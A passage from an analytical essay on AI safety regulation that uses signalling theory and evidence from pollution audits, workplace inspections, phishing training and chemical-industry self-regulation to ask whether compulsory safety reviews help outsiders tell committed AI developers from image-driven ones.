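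If everyone minded the penalty equally, k would be zero and the observer could subtract the penalty's effect. The penalty obscures real concern most when people differ widely in how much they fear it, as AI developers probably do. A company about to sell shares to the public may dread a lawsuit from the Attorney General far more than a company with a single rich owner would, and may write a more thorough safety framework for that reason alone.

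Publicity has a similar effect when people differ in how much they care about their image. When good conduct is more visible, it attracts more credit, so people do more of it, but observers also have more reason to suspect that they did it for show. In one case Bénabou and Tirole work out, making already highly visible conduct eight times as visible only doubles the good conduct that comes from concern about reputation.

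They also consider people who had no choice. Suppose half of all developers are committed and would do a review anyway, the other half would not, and a law compels some of each, but outsiders don't know which. If the law compels a quarter of each group, the credit for having done a review falls from 100 to 80. If it compels everyone, the credit is 50, the same as for a developer outsiders know nothing about. But a developer that skips the review still reveals that it is uncommitted. A universal requirement therefore makes a completed review more like a clean criminal record, which earns few people admiration even though having a record does real harm to a reputation.

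Bénabou and Tirole also predict that a reward or penalty can sometimes reduce good conduct, because people can no longer use that conduct to show that they care. They cite an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. When offered about $7, only 30% did, but when they could give the money to charity, 53% did. The men's figures, 28%, 37% and 33%, changed much less. The experiment is weak evidence about AI developers because it tested small payments to individuals, not legal duties on companies. But even if the threat of a fine leads developers to do more reviews, an observer learns less about their motives from a review done under that threat than from a voluntary one.

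### When the measure rewards skill at gaming it

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows how a signal can come to measure the wrong quality. People in its model differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can push the observed result above that level. Spence's applicants differed in only one respect, so their education could reveal it fully. A single result can't reveal two qualities, and as the stakes rise, it reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

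A later paper, Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, gives a simple formula for this. The observed result equals the natural action plus the product of gaming ability and sensitivity, which is how strongly the reward depends on the result. (A further factor, for how easily anyone can manipulate the result, is set to 1 here.) Suppose developer A would naturally score 60 on a safety rating and has a gaming ability of 5, while developer B would score 40 and has a gaming ability of 30. At a sensitivity of 0, the scores are 60 and 40. At 0.5, they are 62.5 and 55. At 1, they are 65 and 70, so B looks safer than A, although neither has become safer.

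In slides for a talk on *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik list three things that gaming ability can stand for: skill at manipulation, a larger private gain from a good result, and willingness to cheat. An image-driven developer may well have more of the last two, but a company committed to safety can also have the skill, because it can employ people who are good at writing for regulators. Two equally careful developers could then get different ratings because one has the better compliance department.

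The remedy in the later paper is to rely on the result less than seems justified. In Frankel and Kartik's example, a decision-maker keeps adjusting how strongly her decisions depend on the data until she has no reason to change, and ends up with a sensitivity of 0.7. Her decisions would be more accurate at 0.6, because people would then manipulate the data less. But she would have to stay at 0.6 even though the data she then received would seem to justify 0.75. A single customer among many gains little from such restraint, because developers won't change their behaviour for one buyer. A regulator or a very large buyer could influence them, for example by giving the safety framework less weight in its overall judgement of a developer.

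*Muddled Information* adds that showing conduct to a new audience can make it less informative to the existing one. This gives some support to California's decision to keep developers' summaries of internal risks confidential. A developer may write more frankly if customers won't read the summary, although it still has a reason not to alarm the officials who will.

Gaming in these models is pure waste. Rules can also redirect real work, as Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in a 1991 analysis of employees with several tasks. If an employer rewards the task it can measure, employees spend less time on the tasks it can't. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about both kinds of task may do better with weak rewards, or none, for the measurable one.

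A regulator can count weeks of review, hours of training and pages of documentation much more easily than the time a tester spends chasing an odd result that no procedure mentions. If a safety team of ten has to assign four people to the countable work, six remain for everything else. The committed developer stands to lose more from this, because the image-driven one was doing little of the uncountable work to begin with. The two could therefore become more alike in the safety work they do, as well as on paper. The severity of the problem depends on whether the two kinds of work compete for staff time. A tester who has to write up every result may notice more of the odd ones, and a rich developer can hire more testers if it can find them.

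### Rules that might make models less safe

A floor that hides which developers are serious about safety may still be worth having if it makes models safer. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) describe conditions under which a weak floor makes them less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company adapts it, perhaps for use in medicine. The two share the revenue that safety earns. Each pays for the safety it adds, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount, and the developer invests first.

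If the revenue and cost parameters are 1 and the two companies split the revenue equally, then without regulation the developer and the specialist each add 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.5. If a law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure a level of at least 0.4, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to supply all of it. The specialist will do so because it still makes a small profit. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With these numbers, any required minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the companies divide the revenue, some weak minimum imposed only on the specialist lowers safety, provided that each company gets a share.

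Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the law requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to bring the total to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without the law, both would have liked such a deal, but once the developer had paid for its part, the specialist would have gained by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

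In Tsoy's model, by contrast, even a weak minimum safety level never reduces total investment in safety, whether it applies to the provider or to the businesses. Several businesses compete with one another and bargain with the provider over fees, and the provider can charge more for a safer AI model. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on details that a legislator would struggle to observe.

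The Californian law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models mainly bind the original developer, so they differ from the arrangement that backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model. That model and Tsoy's both assume that companies comply with a minimum level of safety, while most of the actual legal duties concern procedures. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks. Because every company in both models only maximises profit, neither model can show whether a minimum safety level helps outsiders identify the companies committed to safety.

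Qi's preprint, which is marked preliminary and has not been peer reviewed, models compulsory delay. Two companies improve their AI models over time, and the first to release wins a larger market share, so both release too early. In the main numerical example, they release at time 0.38, although the best time for society is 2.64. Qi concludes that if a law made each company announce that its model was finished and then wait to release it unchanged, the companies would race to announce instead. With a compulsory wait of 0.19, both would announce at 0.19 and still release at 0.38, but the quality of their models, on a scale from 0 to 1, would fall from about 0.32 to 0.17.

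The proof seems to assume the earlier announcement instead of deriving it. In the preprint's profit formula, the wait delays a company's income by the same length of time whichever date it chooses. This reduces all its possible profits in the same proportion, so the company has no new reason to hurry. On this reading, both companies would announce at 0.38 and release at 0.57, with models of unchanged quality. Qi does say that the result fails if developers can keep improving their models during the wait, if competition is weak, or if the advantage comes from releasing first rather than announcing first.

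A simpler version of the worry doesn't depend on the proof. If a developer decides when its own review period begins, it can declare a model finished before it is, which is one way to fake a review at 6 a week. Freezing the model would make that harder, but it would also stop a committed developer from fixing problems as it found them. If that made the lessons of the review worthless, both developers would bear the full 12 a week, and no length of review would separate them. Qi prefers a minimum quality standard to a waiting period, but acknowledges that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay in practice.

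### What can still inform outsiders

When every developer completes twelve weeks of review, outsiders can still compare the quality of the work by asking who did the testing, how much access the testers had, and whether the tests were hard enough for a dangerous model to fail. A hollow review costs less because it skips these things, so requiring developers to report them in checkable detail makes faking more expensive. If the cost of a convincing fake rose from 6 to 9 a week, the voluntary range that separates the two developers would widen again, from 16⅔–20 weeks to about 11–20.

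The findings are informative too, because a reported flaw can be evidence that a developer is committed to safety. Suppose 60% of new models have a serious flaw. An honest review finds the flaw in 80% of those cases and a hollow one in 10%, and developers report what they find. Committed developers will then report a serious flaw in 48% of their models and image-driven ones in 6%. If half of all developers are committed, a reported flaw raises the probability that a developer is committed from 50% to 89%, and a clean report lowers it to 36%. An outsider who preferred clean reports would therefore tend to favour developers whose reviews were hollow. Reported flaws could become less informative if outsiders began to reward them, because image-driven developers would then report trivial ones.

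Developers may keep bad findings to themselves. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that silence shouldn't protect them for long. Imagine five developers whose models would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test. Each knows its own score and can publish it at no cost, but can't lie about it. If all stay silent, outsiders value each model at the average of 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average for the silent ones is now 30, so the developer with 50 publishes as well. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the lowest scorer is still silent, and outsiders can infer its score. This process, known as unravelling, would reveal every score without a law requiring publication.

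Unravelling depends on outsiders knowing that a silent developer is withholding a score. Suppose there are ten developers and only five have tested their models, with the same scores as before. The other five have nothing to publish, and their models would average 50 if tested. The developers with 30 and 10 can now stay silent, because the seven silent models average about 41. A compulsory review prevents this. Outsiders learn nothing about commitment from a review that everyone does, but they do learn that every developer has results, so they can reasonably ask why one of them won't publish.

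Several other conditions are harder to meet for AI models. Outsiders need some way to check a published result, and the audience has to treat silence as bad news, but many customers never look. Developers can also have good reasons to withhold a result, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a weapon could be useful to criminals, and rivals can learn from test methods. A developer with bad results can then claim one of these reasons. There is also no single score to report, so under laws that let developers choose their own tests, a developer can run ten and give most space to the three that went well without saying anything false.

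A developer's response to a bad finding may be the most informative signal, because the American laws leave that response up to the developer. Suppose a review finds a flaw that would take ten more weeks to fix. At the same weekly costs as before, the delay would cost the committed developer 50 and the image-driven one 120, so only the committed one would delay the release for a reward of 100. A two-week fix would cost them 10 and 24, so both would make it. Outsiders therefore learn more from an expensive response than from a long list of small repairs. They also have to know about the flaw, or a ten-week delay will look like ordinary engineering trouble. An image-driven developer can avoid the choice by running a review that is unlikely to find anything serious.

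## Experiments on audits, inspections and compulsory training

The models so far use invented costs and guesses about how easily fakes are caught. Experiments in other fields can replace some of these with evidence. Researchers have changed how Indian factories hire their pollution auditors, measured the effects of random safety inspections on Californian workplaces, and trained thousands of hospital employees to recognise fraudulent emails. They have also used a laboratory game to test whether people do less when someone imposes a minimum on them. All four experiments help show whether a requirement improves conduct, but only the Indian one checked whether the information outsiders received was true.

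### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced compulsory environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. A private audit firm had to visit each plant in three seasons of the year, measure the pollutants in its exhaust and waste water, and send the readings to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could fine or close a plant that exceeded the pollution limits.

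Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the rules included safeguards against dishonest ones. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

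Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues changed the audit terms for a randomly chosen half of the 473 plants subject to audits in two regions. All 473 were small or medium-sized, and most were textile factories. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the chosen half and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

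Near the end of the experiment, the same colleges repeated readings at a sample of the other plants, where auditors had no warning of re-checks. The auditors, whom the plants had chosen, had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, a mixture of dust and droplets, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the re-checks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

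The re-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very clean plant. The old audits therefore hid some of the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest, and an owner who had paid for good filters could get much the same report as one who hadn't. This is close to a pooling outcome, even though the plants' emissions differed widely.

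The first three rows of the table cover eight air and water pollutants and follow from the researchers' estimates. The last two rows cover only particulate matter.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random auditor, central pay and re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
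| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new terms removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance and made a favourable report much more informative. Under the old terms, at most 66% of the readings that auditors passed were within the limit (55.7 ÷ 84.5), a figure that assumes auditors never failed a compliant reading. Since 56% of all readings were within the limit, a pass gave the regulator little new information. Under the new terms, up to 92% of passed readings could have been within the limit.

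The auditors may not be to blame for the whole difference. Plants knew the audit date in advance, so some may have run their filters that day and switched them off before the unannounced re-check. But that would not easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why auditors charged less than the measurements cost.

Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new terms. The same firms reported more honestly when they had less to gain from pleasing the plant and more to fear from a re-check, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

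### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, a survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new terms, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

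The improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish them severely. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's utilities, compared with under 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit. Owners of plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. This is a discouraging precedent for the American AI laws, because their fines are small.

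In the experiment, more accurate audits helped the regulator tell clean plants from dirty ones. They also led some of the dirtiest plants to clean up because they expected to be caught, as an image-driven company would. An accurate audit can show an outsider what a company does, which may be all a customer needs, but it doesn't show what the company would do if the audits stopped.

Auditing also can't help with companies that don't take part. In the experiment by Duflo and colleagues, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit report each year. Some had legitimate reasons, such as a change of products that made them exempt, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were among the missing in the comparison group. A regulator that looked only at the reports it received would have thought the industry was cleaner than it was.

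### How much depends on who pays

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned and whether anyone repeated the readings, all at once, so it doesn't show that auditors lie because the companies they audit pay them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. They also argue that some of the changes would do little alone. For example, if a central fund paid auditors a generous fee but the plant still chose its auditor, the plant could look for a lenient one and secretly pay it extra.

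The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants with the new terms jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise it, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. That fits the idea that payment distorts judgement, but the study wasn't an experiment, and the agencies may differ in other ways.

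Illinois will let AI developers hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old terms. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, a lenient auditor can hope to be hired again. Gujarat's three-year limit on working for the same plant didn't solve this problem, since an auditor known for leniency could find work at other plants. Duflo and colleagues think reputation may do more to keep auditors honest in markets with only a few large auditors, though they add that recent American experience with such markets is not reassuring. The market for auditing AI developers may turn out to be one of these.

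Random re-checks may be the easiest part to copy. The package that included them removed most false reports, even though the chance of a re-check was only one in five, far below the 71% chance of detection needed to deter faking in the previous section's invented example. One reason is probably that auditors no longer earned anything by lying. Another is that the risk accumulates. An auditor who makes ten visits, each with a one-in-five chance of a re-check, has an 89% chance of at least one.

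But pollution is easier to re-check than an AI developer's safety work. A second engineer can take a sample from the same pipe ten days later, whereas two honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its own framework. Some of the work can be repeated, such as a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. A second team could rerun it if the developer has kept the same version of the model and recorded how the first team ran the test.

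### Random safety inspections in California

A government safety inspector who arrives unannounced doesn't depend on the company for work. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied the effects of such visits in California. It compared 409 workplaces that the state's workplace safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but weren't picked.

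Levine (2012) testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries than the comparison group and spent 26% less on compensating injured workers. If both figures are right, the average cost per injury fell by about 19%, so the remaining injuries may have been milder. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' chances of staying in business. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports that inspected firms in the sample did slightly better on several of these measures. With about 800 workplaces, the study could have missed a small loss or gain in jobs, but it found no evidence that inspections ruin companies.

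This is fairly strong evidence that compulsory inspections can make workplaces safer. But knowing that a factory had been inspected wouldn't have helped a job applicant judge whether its owner was serious about safety, because inspected and uninspected firms differed only in whether the agency happened to pick them. The inspector's findings might have been informative, although the study didn't test whether they helped predict which firms would be safe later.

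California's law on AI developers has no counterpart to these inspections. The European AI Office's powers are a closer match, but their success would be hard to measure in the same way. Workplace injuries are common enough that researchers can detect a 9% difference among a few hundred firms. AI laws aim to prevent catastrophes that may never happen at any one developer, so a regulator would have to count something else, such as dangerous faults that developers failed to find before release.

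### Phishing training at a health system

An inspector can see whether a machine is missing a guard, but a duty to train staff is harder to check because the evidence is usually a list of people who completed a course. Courses on phishing, the use of deceptive emails to obtain passwords or install harmful software, can be tested unusually well because an employer can send staff fake phishing emails and count who clicks.

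*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. The centre had randomly divided its staff into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in an email saw a training page. The page was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the email the person had just clicked. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

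The training had a small but measurable effect, lowering the average share of people who clicked on a phishing link by 1.7 percentage points compared with the untrained group. The wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

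Few people paid attention to the training. They closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the type of page, and more than half of all visits lasted less than ten seconds. Only 24% of cases ended with the training completed. People seeing it for the first time were no more likely to finish than those who had seen it before, so boredom with repeated training doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate.

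This part of the study randomised who received training, but nobody had to finish it, so it was only weakly compulsory. UC San Diego Health also requires every employee to complete an online security course every year. If the course worked and its effect faded over several months, as earlier studies of security training suggest, people who had just taken it should have clicked less often than people who had taken it long before. Ho and colleagues found no such difference. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the study had no group that never took the course, so a small but permanent benefit would not have shown up.

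Earlier studies found larger benefits, and Ho and colleagues offer some explanations. Many of those studies took place in laboratories with volunteers, and in one case the volunteers spent fifteen minutes on the training. Some field studies found that people clicked less as training went on, but they had no untrained group for comparison, so the later emails may have been easier to spot. Siadati and colleagues also reported a benefit in 2017 at a company with 19,000 employees, but they estimated it with a statistical model instead of random assignment.

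The randomised trials in workplaces that Ho and colleagues describe are less favourable. In 2014, Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff. In 2022, Lain and colleagues found that, among 14,000 employees over fifteen months, trained people clicked on phishing emails more often than untrained ones. In a smaller follow-up, the same group found that training brought a modest improvement, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well, so the training may have helped mainly by reminding people that phishing exists.

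In one more hopeful result from the UC San Diego trial, people who had completed an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to click later than people who had received one but not finished it. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues lean cautiously towards the first explanation, because finishing a plain text page brought no similar benefit. But answering a series of questions takes more patience than clicking a button under a page of text, so finishing the interactive exercise may also have been a better sign that someone was careful.

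The trial mainly tested whether training makes an organisation safer, and the effect was small. It also gives reason to doubt the completion rate and the share of staff who fall for test emails, two figures that an organisation might publish as proof that it takes safety seriously. On average, 84% of employees were up to date with the annual course when a fake email arrived, but how recently someone had taken it did not predict whether they would click. An employer could reduce the share who fall for test emails far more by sending emails that are easier to spot than by training anyone. Outsiders comparing two employers would need to know that both had sent the same emails, just as they would need to know that two AI developers had run the same safety tests.

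Spotting a fake email during a busy hospital shift is very different from deciding whether to stop the launch of an AI model. A longer course for a small team of specialists, with live instruction and realistic exercises, might work much better. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that very different methods could outperform the ones they studied. But if a law required only that staff complete a course, a developer could comply by offering one that most of them barely read.

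### Whether a minimum makes people do less

Most of the trained employees did no worse than the untrained ones, but a laboratory experiment suggests that some requirements could reduce effort by offending people who would have made an effort anyway. In Kosfeld and Falk's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), one player, the agent, decides how much to do for another, the principal. The principal first chooses whether to impose a minimum. Most agents did less for a principal who imposed one. When the researchers asked how they felt, most of those who had reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

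Whether a minimum benefits the principal overall depends on how high it is. In an invented example, half of all agents would give 30 if trusted and the other half would give nothing. Any minimum offends the generous half, who then give only 20 (or the minimum, if that is higher), while the selfish half give exactly the minimum. A minimum of 5 lowers the average from 15 to 12.5, but a minimum of 20 raises it to 20. Kosfeld and Falk similarly found that the principal's payoff neither rose nor fell steadily as control became tighter.

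A minimum can also make it harder to tell generous agents from selfish ones, a drawback the experiment didn't measure. On the same numbers, generous agents would give 30 without a minimum and selfish ones would give nothing, so an observer who saw only what each agent gave could easily tell them apart. A minimum of 5 would shrink the gap to 15, and a minimum of 20, which benefits the principal most, would eliminate it.

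Later results suggest that the loss of effort is real but usually modest. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low and medium minimums four times, with 476 students in total. They too found that a minimum reduced what some agents were willing to do, but unlike in the original experiment, the loss was usually too small to cancel much of the gain from holding everyone else to the minimum.

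Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also used the original study's questions to ask participants how motivated they would be in imaginary workplaces, and got similar answers. They then ran the game with 228 more people who were paid a flat fee whatever they did, and the loss from control clearly outweighed the gain. So people seem to resent control more when nothing is at stake for them. AI developers who warn that regulation will reduce their employees' goodwill may be sincere and still overestimate the effect.

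The effect would probably also be weaker under a safety law, because the agents in the game were reacting to a particular person who had chosen not to trust them. A legislature that sets the same minimum requirements for every large developer does not single any of them out for distrust, and a company may not take offence as a person does. Its safety researchers might, especially if the new rules replaced work they valued with forms. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a manager should introduce a requirement to those researchers than about whether the law should contain one.

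### What a trial at AI developers could look like

None of these experiments took place at an AI developer, and a similar one would be difficult to run there. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,700 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference in failure rates. There are only a few large AI developers, so if a regulator imposed a rule on a random half of them, ordinary differences between the companies would probably hide any effect.

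A regulator could randomise which safety tests are repeated, rather than which developers are regulated. Suppose developers published the results of 200 tests in a year, and an independent team then chose 40 of them at random to repeat. The team could estimate how often the published results were wrong and whether the errors favoured the developers, as the re-checks did in Gujarat. This would measure the accuracy of the reports directly, without leaving any developer unregulated for comparison.

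Regulators sometimes agree to such experiments. The Gujarat regulator helped design the audit trial, and Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later study by Levine, Johnson and Toffel of federal inspections at some of the most hazardous workplaces in the United States. The European AI Office may be the best placed to try an experiment with AI models, because it can already demand access to them.

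## Statistical studies of safety programmes in other industries

Regulators rarely randomise safety rules, so most of the evidence comes from comparing firms that took part in a programme with firms that didn't. If certified factories have fewer accidents than others, certification may have made them safer, or safer factories may have been more likely to seek certification. Researchers call the first a treatment effect and the second a selection effect.

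Firms that adopt a safety practice may already differ from those that don't. This selection can make a programme look better or worse at reducing accidents than it is, which is a problem for a legislator, but it also makes the practice a signal that an outsider can use to judge a firm. In Spence's example, a degree doesn't make workers more productive, and employers can use it to identify productive workers only because those workers are more likely to get one.

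Suppose half the factories in an industry volunteer for a safety certificate. Beforehand, the volunteers had 4 injuries a year per 100 workers and the other factories had 5. Afterwards, the volunteers have 3 and the others still have 5. Half of the gap of 2 comes from selection (the volunteers were already safer) and half from treatment (the programme made them safer). A job applicant who only wants a safe workplace can use the certificate without knowing how much each contributed.

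If a law now requires every factory to be certified, and certification works equally well for the reluctant factories, their injuries fall from 5 to 4. The industry average falls from 4 to 3.5, but the applicant can no longer use certification to tell the factories with 3 injuries from those with 4. If the reluctant factories comply only on paper, they stay at 5 injuries and hold the same certificate as the factories with 3.

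### Compulsory planning in American states

The closest precedent for California's requirement to write a safety framework is a group of state laws on toxic chemicals. These laws required manufacturing plants to review their production processes and write a plan for preventing pollution. Each plant chose its own goals and methods, as developers do in their safety frameworks. This approach is called management-based regulation.

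Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants in 14 states that had passed planning laws with plants elsewhere. The data tracked plants over several years, so she could test whether plants under a planning law improved faster than others, not only whether they were cleaner. Toxic releases fell by roughly 30% more at plants under these laws, and those plants were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The advantage lasted about six years after a state adopted its law.

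There are at least two possible explanations for why the effect faded. Plants may have found the cheap improvements in their first few plans, leaving little to find later. Or managers may have started copying the previous year's plan and changing the date, which would be hollow compliance. The first explanation should apply less to AI developers, because new models bring new hazards, but the second could apply just as much, because their staff can also tire of writing the same document.

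Plants did not choose whether these laws covered them, so the most obvious kind of selection is absent. But the states that passed the laws may have voters who care more about pollution, and may have pressed their factories in other ways at the same time. Some of the 30% could therefore come from those states' politics rather than from the plans.

The release figures are also self-reported. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar planning rules, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. A plant that has just reviewed its processes might discover emissions it had been missing, in which case the real improvement would be larger than the reported one.

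Every plant covered had to have a plan, so outsiders could have learned from a plan only by reading it, and they often couldn't. In Massachusetts, for example, the full plan stayed at the plant, and the law didn't require the owner to carry it out. California, by contrast, requires AI developers to publish their frameworks and follow them.

### Who joined Responsible Care

An industry can also impose planning duties on itself. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, group the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with planning duties under environmental law. The programme requires managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan and train staff, but doesn't specify how safe a plant has to be.

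The chemical industry's trade association created the programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one company hurt the others too.

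Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices, and submit a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the assessment. When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox took each plant's toxic emissions from federal reports and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. They compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. The data ran from 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies.

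In 1990, members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. An outsider who took membership as a sign of clean production would have been misled. Spence's theory predicts this when membership costs a dirty company no more than a clean one and may benefit the dirty company more, since activists and regulators are more likely to target it.

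The evidence that dirty companies joined to hide is weaker than it looks, though. The programme was adopted only a few months before or after the 1990 data, and existing members of the association had to take part. Many had presumably joined the association for other reasons, long before the programme existed. King and Lenox did not find that dirty companies joined the programme in large numbers afterwards, or that clean ones left in large numbers. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

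King and Lenox argue that a programme like this can make an industry harder to judge. If companies responded to public pressure in their own ways, outsiders could learn something from the differences. Companies that adopt a common code look alike, and one that has an accident can cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". A law that gives every AI developer the same list of topics to cover could have a similar effect, although a common list also makes the documents easier to compare.

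### Whether members became safer

King and Lenox also found that members cleaned up more slowly than other companies, after adjusting for size, line of business and starting emissions. A stricter analysis used changes in membership to remove any fixed difference between members and other companies. It showed no significant effect either way, but few companies joined or left during the period, so there was little data for this analysis. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half. After 1990, companies outside the programme improved faster than before, while members improved at the same rate as before.

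In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought this left the question open. Companies may join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want help, which would make the programme look less effective than it is, or because they intend to cut pollution anyway, which would make it look more effective. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrusted the figures on yearly changes in output that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

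Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow has then done some of the work that membership requires, so joining becomes cheaper, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The Louisiana plant's membership then has little to do with its own pollution, so comparing it with similar plants outside the programme should give a better estimate of what membership does. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for this problem, but such checks can't rule it out entirely.

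Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year at other plants, so a simple comparison would have favoured the programme. After correcting for who joined, an early version of the study found that membership did not reduce this pollution on average, and in several analyses raised it by 7% to 9%.

The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised total toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Average pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so on this estimate membership cancelled about four years of that decline. The size of the effect depends on what the researchers measured and how. Researchers also disagree about other voluntary programmes. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe some as convinced that such programmes cut pollution and others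 as equally convinced that they do nothing or make it worse.

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which studied workplace accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

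The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affects a company's accidents only by influencing whether it joins. I would not put much weight on that assumption, because a company that replaces leaking valves to satisfy a pollution inspector may also prevent an explosion. But both methods suggest that the programme reduced members' accidents.

One possible explanation for why the programme reduced accidents but increased pollution is that an explosion stops production, injures the company's own workers and gets into the newspapers, while a steady release of chemicals may do none of these things. A company acting purely in its own interest would have reason to follow the programme's advice on accidents and neglect its advice on pollution. If this is right, an AI developer's good record on failures that its clients notice would be weak evidence of how much it does to prevent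 harm to strangers.

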